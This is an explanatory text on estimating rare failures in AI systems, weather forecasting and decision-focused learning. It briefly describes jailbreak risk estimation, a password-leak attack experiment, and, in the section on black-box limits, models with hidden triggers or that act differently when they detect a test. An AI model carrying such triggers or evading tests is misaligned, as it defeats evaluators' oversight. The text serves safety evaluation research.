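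The method depends heavily on the proposal distribution. Suppose the car also fails whenever a child runs out from behind a bus, and this also happens in one situation in a million. The true failure rate is then two in a million. The 500 ordinary situations have only about one chance in 2,000 of including such a child, so the tester will almost certainly report half the true rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. If the child does appear, that single failure has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about one in 500. If the proposal distribution left out the child altogether, the estimate would be wrong however many cases the tester ran.

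Wu and Hilton (2024) tried the method on three very small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Wu and Hilton gave the models eight kinds of random text, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a model would rate one particular token as the most likely to come next. They first found the true answers by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. Then they picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would usually not find the token.

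One version of importance sampling sampled tokens more often if they tended to raise the target output's score. It treated each position in the input separately, so it could miss an output that depends on a combination of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end. Another version took a random walk through whole inputs and could account for such combinations.

Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that causes the rare output. Their main extrapolation method splits the network's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then recombines parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the rare output. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and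 both did better than plain sampling. But if importance sampling finds no input that causes the rare output, its estimate is zero.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation comes from structural engineering, where engineers have used it for over two decades to estimate the chance that a structure fails. It breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. The tester needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. For a car, it could be based on the smallest gap to another vehicle. The procedure is then:

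1. Run a batch of ordinary cases and score them.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores, and use the lowest of those scores as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the surviving cases until the batch is full again. Accept only changes that stay above the threshold, and accept them at rates that preserve how common the cases are relative to one another in real use.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches actual failure, then measure the share of the last batch that fails.

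If F₁, F₂ and so on stand for passing each threshold, the estimate is a product:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(failure given the last threshold)

Multiplying the probabilities of five steps, each one in ten, gives a probability of one in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that measuring such a small probability in steps takes about 100,000 runs, compared with 10 million for plain sampling with a relative error of 10%.

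This works only if near misses exist and the score detects them. If a language model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one exact code phrase, a prompt with half of the phrase gets a normal answer, so a score based on the answers gives the tester no reason to keep that prompt over another. A score can also be too narrow. If it measures only the gap to other vehicles, the batches fill with close passes and lose cases in which the car nearly left the road.

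Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied a method closely related to subset simulation to Wu and Hilton's problem. How far the target token trails the model's top choice gave them a good score. They made the method's small changes to the network's internal states because text can change only in discrete steps. Some of the resulting states may not correspond to any real text.

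They also changed how to grade the estimates. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. For a true probability T and an estimate E, Parulekar and Liu's measure is:

loss = ∫ (t − T)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = T to t = E

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. With α at 1.5, an estimate ten times too low produces about the same loss as one ten times too high, and a larger α increases the loss for the low estimate.

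The importance sampling methods did poorly under this grading because they often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs. With α at 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method was the best on two of the models and tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation beat it, because extrapolation's estimates tend to be too high. The best method depends on what the estimate is for, just as the bank's cut-off depends on the cost of each mistake. These experiments are still far from real use, since the largest model had four layers, the inputs were random tokens, and a "true" probability of one in a billion was based on only about four observed cases.

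In most applications, nobody knows how to write down a score for how close a case is to failure. Wang and colleagues built a system, SCARCE, that learns one from labelled examples. A network converts each case into a list of numbers, and SCARCE scores a new case by its position relative to known failures and known successes. They first tested it on slightly altered images of handwritten digits, running a million trials per image to establish the true failure rate, which averaged 0.40%. SCARCE also gave 0.40%, while subset simulation with a conventional score gave 0.96%. SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation.

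Wang and colleagues then tested SCARCE on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its own rules. Its estimates were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, although the reference rates themselves were uncertain by about 28%. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, so these failures were rare only because they multiplied that rate by an assumed share of attackers, such as one user in 1,000. On another style of attack, the error was about 42% until they recalibrated the system with labelled examples of that style, which cut it to 2.9%.

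SCARCE comes with a mathematical guarantee that, under the paper's assumptions, its estimate has a 95% chance of being less than 20 times the true probability. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, and an estimate that is too low is usually the more dangerous mistake.

### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst result in a large deployment from the near misses in a small test. A language model's answers to the same query can vary, so it might give a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by repeating the query, or calculate the probability of one specific answer directly from the model.

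Jones and colleagues convert each probability P into a score, −log(−log P). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the score that one query in n exceeds should rise roughly linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose that one query in 100 scores above −2.0 (a probability of 0.06%) and one in 1,000 scores above −1.7 (0.4%). The line then predicts that one in 100,000 will score above −1.1 (about 5%).

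They tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even then, a small test may contain no queries of the most dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts labelled toxic, and measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. A better forecasting method might not help much, because no forecast from common prompts alone can be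 accurate if a model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones.

They therefore trained the model so that its near misses would better predict its worst failures. In their main language experiment, a small model had instructions never to reveal a password, and about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. With 44 test prompts and 891 prompts in use, the formula above gives a more than 80% chance that the test includes no strong attacks but real use includes at least one. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stood in for real use. They made a forecast from the small set, compared it with the worst results in the large one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error.

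A model can also become predictable by failing everywhere. In one run that had no safeguard and kept the same split throughout, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main experiments used only adjustments that lowered the risk on a prompt.

The method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both reduced the worst leaks by about the same amount. In a grid game with rare layouts full of traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as simply training the agent to play well. A gentler version cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. But the training had included the same kinds of prompts and layouts as the new ones, so the method may not work for an attack that nobody thought of.

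### Conditions that are missing from the tests

No number of tests can reveal a failure that happens only under conditions the tests leave out. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how large the resulting error must be. In a black-box evaluation, the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose that snow makes up a share ε of test trips and a share δ of real ones. Two cars behave identically without snow, but in snow one of them has an average loss that is higher by L. The tester can't tell them apart unless it snows, and the chance that it never does in m test trips is (1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava proves that, for any way of estimating the real risk from these tests, the average error for at least one of the cars is no smaller than:

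(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If half of a driver's trips are in snow and the worse car fails on an extra 20% of those, the two cars' risks differ by 10 percentage points (δL), and the error in estimating the risk is at least 2.5 points before any testing. If one test trip in 1,000 is snowy, 3,000 test trips lower this minimum to about 0.12 points. If none are, ε is zero and the minimum is still 2.5 points after a billion trips. The actual error is then larger, because the tester can do no better than guess halfway between the two risks, which is 5 points from both. By the rule of three, a million dry-weather trips without a failure limit the failure rate in those conditions to about three in a million, but they put no limit on the failure rate in snow.

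Srivastava's result is about worst cases and doesn't imply that ordinary models behave this way. A car's performance on wet roads usually gives some indication of how it will do in snow, and a tester who thinks of snow can test the car in it. The limit matters more for conditions nobody thought of, for triggers deliberately hidden in a model, and for models that behave differently when they detect a test. Srivastava suggests examining a model's internal workings as one way around the limit. But the paper's method for estimating risk from such an examination requires samples from real use, which nobody has for conditions that have not yet occurred.

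## What weather forecasting shows about unprecedented events

When a driving model fails at roadworks, researchers cannot easily tell whether it had too few examples of roadworks or failed for some other reason. This is easier to test in weather forecasting, because forecasters can check every forecast against what happened a few days later and the standard training data are public. Researchers can delete one kind of storm from those data, retrain a model and see what changes.

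A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current weather and solves equations for how air moves, heats up and carries moisture. A learned model uses a neural network fitted to decades of past weather instead of these equations. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead and repeats that step to forecast later times.

Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that they usually get their starting conditions from a physics-based system too. The training period typically runs from 1979 to the late 2010s, so it may not include an event that happens once a century. Climate scientists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but so rare that the record doesn't contain one.

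### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans by removing strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that needs little enough computing to be trained many times. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every snapshot of the world's weather in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five grades.

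It also removed a quarter of the training data, which could have hurt the model by itself. As a control, Sun and colleagues made a second data set of the same size by deleting snapshots at random while keeping all the strong storms. Two more data sets lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of the model on each of these four sets and on the full data, 25 models in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. (Category 5 here means a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5.)

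The models trained on the full data did fairly well, though their predicted storms were somewhat too weak. Models trained with a random quarter of the data removed did about as well. The models trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, but these models always predicted that it would first weaken, then slowly recover to about Category 3. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than anything tropical in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken.

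Nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong. The usual tests would also have missed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms were as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

This is much stronger evidence that missing examples cause failures than a low score on a hard test would be, because the control models were trained on the same amount of data and differed only in which snapshots were removed.

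Removing strong storms from only one ocean had a much milder effect. Models trained without strong storms from either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic still predicted that Category 5 storms in that basin would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as the full model's. The remaining gap may be due to having fewer strong storms to learn from, since the Western Pacific supplied about half of all those removed.

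Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressures, and plenty of them remained in every data set, but they did not help. They get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Pressure and wind are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can use examples from another region if the storms work in the same way, and that matching on one variable is not enough.

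The researchers tested only one model and one kind of extreme, cyclones. They expect other learned models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they haven't tested this. Some other extremes may be easier to extrapolate to than cyclones.

### Dubai's rain and storms from elsewhere

A real gray swan occurred on 16 April 2024, when Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain in a day. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, puts the total at a year and a half's worth of rain. ERA5 shows an average of 60 mm in 12 hours over a 100 by 100 km square around the city, compared with a previous high of 33 mm for that area in the training data.

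Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined how two learned models handled the storm. GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm even eight days ahead. FuXi got the time and place right, but its five-day forecast put the peak below 33 mm.

They consider two ways a model could forecast such an event. Extrapolation means learning from weaker storms in the same place and continuing the pattern. Translocation means learning from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way. The training data contained many storms of the same type as Dubai's, with at least as much rain, at similar latitudes elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The humidity and the southerly wind over Dubai were each high but not unprecedented. Their combination was new to Dubai but had occurred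 elsewhere in the hemisphere.

This makes translocation the more likely explanation for GraphCast's success, but Sun and colleagues did not prove it. To prove it, they would have had to remove the similar storms from the training data and retrain GraphCast, which was too expensive. They found that conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific influence its rain forecast for Dubai. This shows that the model can use distant information, but not that it learned from distant storms.

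Having similar storms in the training data was not enough either, since FuXi had them too and still underestimated the peak. GraphCast did poorly on the heaviest rain of this type across the hemisphere, including a December 2023 storm in Florida that brought 90 mm in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to rarity and partly to spectral bias, the difficulty neural networks have in learning fine detail. More examples might help with rarity but do little about spectral bias.

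### Why a good average forecast misses records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined many more events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever a temperature or wind speed in 2020 went beyond every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many were neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm.

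Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The learned models mostly had smaller errors on ordinary weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The learned models forecast too few records, and they underestimated record heat by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin over the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

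Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison was unfair because of what the learned models were trained to predict. The three models each give a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error or something close to it. If Y is tomorrow's temperature and a is the forecast, the expected squared error is:

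E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero when a is the mean of the possible outcomes. A model trained this way therefore learns to predict the mean.

Suppose that the record is 39°C and that tomorrow's high has an 80% chance of being 36°C and a 20% chance of being 41°C. The mean, 37°C, minimizes the expected squared error, which is 4, compared with 5 for a forecast of 36°C and 20 for a forecast of 41°C. This forecast is below the record despite the one in five chance of breaking it, and is 4 degrees too low if the record is broken. If the hotter outcome were 46°C instead, the mean would be 38°C and the forecast would be 8 degrees too low. So even a model that extrapolated well and forecast the mean perfectly would underestimate record temperatures, and the error would grow with the margin by which the record was broken.

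The same thing happens across a map. Suppose a storm will drop 60 mm of rain on one of two towns and none on the other, and each town is equally likely to be hit. Forecasting 60 mm for one town and none for the other has an expected total squared error of 3,600. Forecasting 30 mm for both has an error of 1,800, so training favours the blurred map, even though it matches neither possible outcome.

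HRES is a single simulation and does no such averaging, so it can predict an extreme correctly, miss it or overshoot it. Wessel and colleagues checked their argument by averaging the many runs of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. This average also did much worse on records than HRES, so averaging makes even a physics-based forecast look weak on extremes.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. Choosing cases where a record occurred favours any model that forecasts too many records, so they also tested cases where the forecast exceeded the record. HRES still did better. That result is harder to explain by averaging, because a correct mean forecast should be right on average in the cases where it exceeds the record.

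However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same kind of statistical correction to HRES and the three learned models. After the correction, GraphCast and FuXi were usually more informative than HRES about extremes, including record-breaking ones. Forecasts that understate extremes can evidently still contain information about which days will be extreme.

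### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A fairer comparison is between ensembles, which produce dozens of forecasts to represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. The share of heat records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble was 39–45% for the physics-based ensemble, 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 physics-based forecasts made 36 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave it a substantial probability.

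A model could avoid misses by always forecasting records, so the evaluation also included the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score on records was 24% better than that of the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 also forecast about the right number of records, while the physics-based ensemble forecast too few.

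Much of the difference in misses arose because the physics-based ensemble's forecasts were too close together. A simple statistical correction cut its misses to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2's. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and its Brier score improved by only 14%.

The size of the learned models' advantage depends on which data are taken as the true temperatures. Wessel and colleagues used the starting conditions of HRES, which were also used to fine-tune WeatherNext 2. These data contain 795,818 record temperatures for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores on records at some hours. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again did better, but by a smaller margin than with the HRES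 data. At the stations, 50–52% of records were higher than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

Some of these records may also have had local precedents in the model's training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years 1979 to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced forecasts for 2022 had trained on data through 2021. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, avoided this problem by using records through 2021. They tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on a coarser grid and mostly against ERA5.

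All four still beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records, and their relative advantage grew for temperatures far beyond the record. On a measure that covers both whether a record is broken and by how much, their two-day forecasts scored 18–34% better at the record itself and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. But only 28 cases went that far, and some of them probably came from the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from times when temperatures did not get that high, because the physics-based ensemble had forecast such extreme heat about eight times too often. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error over the full range of its forecasts was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's.

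Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but a system that does so can still miss a disaster. The learned ensembles did better in the cases where extreme cold occurred. Their advantage for wind often disappeared at longer forecast lengths and for winds further beyond the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison of single forecasts. When they measured errors against ERA5, HRES fell behind on temperature records but still led on the strength of record winds.

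### New to a place or new to the model

An event that is unprecedented at one location need not be unprecedented in a global model's training data, as *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out. A temperature that breaks London's July record would be unremarkable in Seville, and a January record may be an ordinary April temperature in the same place. Forecasting a record for one place and month is therefore a less demanding test than Sun and colleagues' removal experiment, which left no strong tropical cyclones from anywhere in the training data.

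The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The tests on records measure how well forecasts work on the extremes that now occur, most of which may have counterparts elsewhere. They can't establish how well forecasts would work on a heatwave beyond anything in the global data, and Wessel and colleagues say they have not ruled out limits on extrapolation. The removal experiment shows what can happen when there is no counterpart, but not how often this occurs. It also used a model that gives a single forecast, so it doesn't show how a newer ensemble would do after the same treatment.

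Recent cyclones fit this pattern only partly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on the storms of 2025. The test covered 41 of the 53 storms, because tracking software found the others in too few forecasts to score them. For about 90% of the 41, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the European physics-based ensemble did. But FGN's peak winds were too weak, at least for the first several days, while the physics-based ensemble's were closer to the reference data.

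Accurate track forecasts are weak evidence that a model has learned about rare storms. Cyclones are steered by large-scale winds that are not themselves rare. This is probably why Sun and colleagues' models could predict the paths of Category 5 storms without any strong storms in their training data. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

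The weak winds may not be due to rarity either. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and FGN's storms remained closer to ERA5's in strength even after FGN was fine-tuned on better data. If the training data record a violent storm as a moderate one, more storms with the same error would not teach the model the right wind speed. FGN did reproduce the relation between wind and pressure well, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

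### Generating storms that have not happened

If the record has no storm of the right kind, developers could try to generate one, as they do with dangerous driving scenes. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. They looked for a small change in the weather two days earlier that would have made it hit the US mid-Atlantic coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

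The experiment used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a learned correction. Gradient descent adjusted the starting weather and left the model's parameters fixed. The loss fell as the pressure at the target point approached a very low value, and it penalized large changes to the starting weather. After 1,000 rounds, the simulated storm turned west and its pressure reached 919 hPa, lower than Hurricane Sandy's 940 hPa. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a similar storm.

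Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data, but the method has serious limits. The model's grid cells are about 300 km wide, too wide to represent the core of a hurricane. The search also doesn't estimate how likely a storm is, so a developer would not know how often to include it.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, also estimated probabilities. They ran 400 copies of a simplified physics-based climate model and used a fast learned model to forecast which copies were heading for a heatwave. At intervals, they duplicated those copies and dropped others, much as subset simulation does. This gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The learned model on its own, trained on 100 simulated years, got the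 frequency wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. It ranked the copies well enough to guide the search, but the physics-based model was needed to simulate the extreme heatwaves.

That approach needs equations that still hold for events nobody has recorded. Meteorologists have them, at least approximately, but a bank has nothing similar for new kinds of fraud.

A purely learned generator may sometimes produce events outside the range of its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, whose developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey. Given only the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and a general setting for extreme storms, StormGen generated many storms in the range of duration and intensity that its training data lacked. This does not show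 whether such storms would improve forecasts. Researchers could test that directly by adding generated Category 5 storms to Sun and colleagues' data set without strong cyclones, retraining the model, and testing it on real Category 5 storms.

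## How accurate predictions lead to bad decisions

A forecast can be as accurate as possible and still lead to a bad decision. In the earlier weather example, tomorrow's high had an 80% chance of being 36°C and a 20% chance of being 41°C, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error was 37°C. A city that opens cooling centres only when the forecast is above 39°C would keep them closed, even if opening them unnecessarily costs little and people would die without them on a 41°C day. More data would not help, because the forecast is already the true mean. The developers chose squared error without knowing about the cooling centres.

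### Setting the cut-off from the costs

The bank's cut-off of about 1% is one case of a general rule. If p is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, blocking has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If F is $5 and M is $500, the cut-off is 5/505. Doubling both costs would leave the cut-off unchanged, because only their ratio matters.

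Now suppose one payment is going to a hospital supplier, and wrongly blocking it would delay a delivery and cost $5,000. The cut-off for this payment is 5,000/5,500, or about 91%. The table compares it with an ordinary payment when both have a 5% chance of being fraudulent.

| Payment | Cost of a wrong block | Cut-off | Expected cost of blocking | Expected cost of letting it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
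| Ordinary | $5 | 1% | $4.75 | $25 |
| To the hospital supplier | $5,000 | 91% | $4,750 | $25 |

The bank should block the first payment and approve the second. A model trained only on fraud labels can't distinguish between them, even if it gets both probabilities right. The supplier's name may be in the data, but the model would learn from it only how often payments to that supplier are fraudulent. The bank could solve this without changing the model, by looking up the cost of a wrong block for each payment and adjusting the cut-off. This requires somebody who knows about the deliveries. It also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the payments with a score of 5% are fraudulent.

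Errors in the probabilities also matter much more when they change a decision. Suppose that half of a group of payments have a true fraud probability of 60% and the other half 2%. An old model gives them 50% and 2%, and a new model gives them 60% and 0.5%. The new model's average squared error in these probabilities is about 44 times smaller. But if the bank blocks payments with a predicted fraud probability above 1%, the old model blocks all of these payments, while the new one lets through those with a 2% risk. Letting one of those through has an expected cost of $10, compared with $4.90 for blocking it. The bank would therefore lose more money with the new model, even though its tests would show a clear improvement.

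### Regret

Many systems feed predictions into a larger calculation. A delivery company, for example, might predict the travel time on every road and then have a computer find the fastest route. Researchers call this predict-then-optimise. Here is an invented example with two routes, with times in minutes:

| | Route A | Route B | Total squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
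| True times | 40 | 50 | | | |
| First predictor | 46 | 45 | 61 | B | 10 |
| Second predictor | 20 | 80 | 1,300 | A | 0 |

The first predictor is much more accurate but leads to the slower route. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) explains this kind of choice with a graph that has the cost of one option on each axis. The two options cost the same along the diagonal. A prediction leads to the right choice whenever it is on the same side of the diagonal as the true costs, however far it is from them. According to the paper, training on decisions should therefore produce some predictions that are far from the true costs but on the correct side.

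The minutes lost are the regret, the usual way to measure decision loss in this field. If c is the list of true costs, ĉ the list of predicted costs, and w*(ĉ) the decision that looks best according to the predictions, then

regret = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

The first term is the true cost of the decision made, and the second is the true cost of the best decision. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposed training models on this difference and named it the SPO loss. Training a model on the quality of its decisions is now called decision-focused learning.

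Regret is hard to minimise directly. If the first predictor lowered its estimate for route A from 46 minutes to 45.5, the choice would stay the same and so would the regret. The regret changes only when the two predictions cross, and then it drops all at once from 10 to 0. Gradient descent doesn't work here because the slope is zero almost everywhere. The number of classification errors is hard to minimise for the same reason, and Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it is a special case of their loss.

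They therefore derived a substitute, SPO+:

SPO+ = [the largest value of (c − 2ĉ) · w over all allowed decisions w] + 2ĉ · w*(c) − c · w*(c)

With two options, this becomes much simpler. Let G be how much cheaper the better option really is, and Ĝ how much cheaper the model predicts it to be (a negative number if the model prefers the wrong option). Then

SPO+ = max(0, G − 2Ĝ)

In the example, G is 10. The first predictor has a Ĝ of −1 and a loss of 12, and the second has a Ĝ of 60 and a loss of 0. The substitute loss is never smaller than the regret, and it falls steadily as a wrong prediction improves. It is also convex, so gradient descent on a simple model, such as a linear one, can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

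To decide which way to adjust the predictions, the computer solves the routing problem again, replacing each predicted time with 2ĉ − c, which is twice the predicted time minus the actual time. For the first predictor, this gives 52 minutes for A and 40 for B, so the computer chooses B. The correct choice is A, so training lowers the predicted time for A and raises the one for B. The method works with any program that can solve the routing problem, which makes it practical for problems with thousands of possible decisions.

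Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret. The proof assumes that costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean, and that a single decision is best for the mean costs. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) extends this result by bounding the regret of models that only come close to minimising SPO+. But ordinary least squares also minimises regret under the conditions of the first proof, so SPO+ can only do better when some of those conditions fail.

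### Models too simple to get everything right

A perfect prediction has zero regret, so accuracy and good decisions don't conflict in principle. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that the gradient of the regret can be computed from the gradient of the squared error by filtering out the part of the error that doesn't affect the decision. Training to reduce regret therefore differs from training to reduce squared error mainly in which errors it tries to remove. This difference matters most when a model can't remove them all.

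Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the real relationship, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes. One has a fixed cost of 1, and the cost of the other depends on some condition x, such as the weather. The best choice changes when x is about 1. A least-squares line fits the data well overall but puts the change at 4, so using it leads to the wrong choice when x is between about 1 and 4. A line that fits the data much worse puts the change in nearly the right place.

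In this example, Liu recommends collecting data where x is between 0 and 2, because a small error there can change the decision. Observations with x above 4 make the predictions more accurate, but the right choice there is already clear. For the bank, this would mean investigating more payments with scores near the cut-off and fewer with scores of 90%.

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested their method, SPO+, on a simulated five-by-five grid of junctions with 40 roads, where the task was to find the lowest-cost route between opposite corners. The true costs depended on five known factors through polynomials of degree 1 to 8. Most of the models they compared were linear, so a higher degree meant a worse mismatch between model and true costs. For degrees 1 and 2, SPO+ and least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ was generally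 the best. A random forest, a flexible model made of many decision trees, matched it only with 5,000 training examples.

### A trial with phone calls to mothers

The best practical test comes from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening, and health workers can phone only a few each week to encourage them. A model uses data such as age, income and education to predict how likely each woman is to listen next week, with and without a call. A second program ranks the women by how much a call would help.

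*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations based on ARMMAN's data in which a model trained for accuracy made the best predictions but clearly worse choices about whom to call. A likely reason is that the choice depends on the difference a call makes, while most of the data are about weeks without a call. In ARMMAN's field studies of 2021 and 2022, more than 80% of the women never received a call.

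Results from the deployed system are suggestive but weaker evidence. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared three field studies of the model when trained for accuracy. In April 2021, its average prediction error was 0.382, and the calls cut the loss of listeners by more than 30%. In May 2022, the error was lower (0.345), but the calls had no statistically significant benefit. However, each study involved different women and training data. The January 2022 study, which had the highest error, also found no significant benefit, as one would expect if accuracy did matter.

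Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe a randomised trial that compared a model trained for accuracy with one trained for the final decision. The trial had 9,000 participants in three equal groups, one of which received no calls. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, using a list from one of the models. The researchers counted a woman as engaged in any week when she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and added up each week's decline in engagement since the start of the trial. The total was 1,765 in the group without calls. Calls guided by the accuracy-trained model prevented 181 of these losses, about a tenth, and calls guided by the decision-trained model prevented 560, almost a third.

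Both groups received the same number of calls, so the difference came from who was called. This is good evidence that decision-focused training can matter outside simulations, but it is only one trial, and benefits vary a lot between studies. The accuracy-trained system from April 2021 did about as well against its own control group as the decision-trained system did here.

Listening to messages is also only a means to better health. In a later study with the decision-trained system, women who had received calls scored 0.306 on whether they were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 0.244 for similar women who had not received calls. The study had no group whose calls were assigned by an accuracy-trained system, so it is stronger evidence for the programme as a whole than for the training method.

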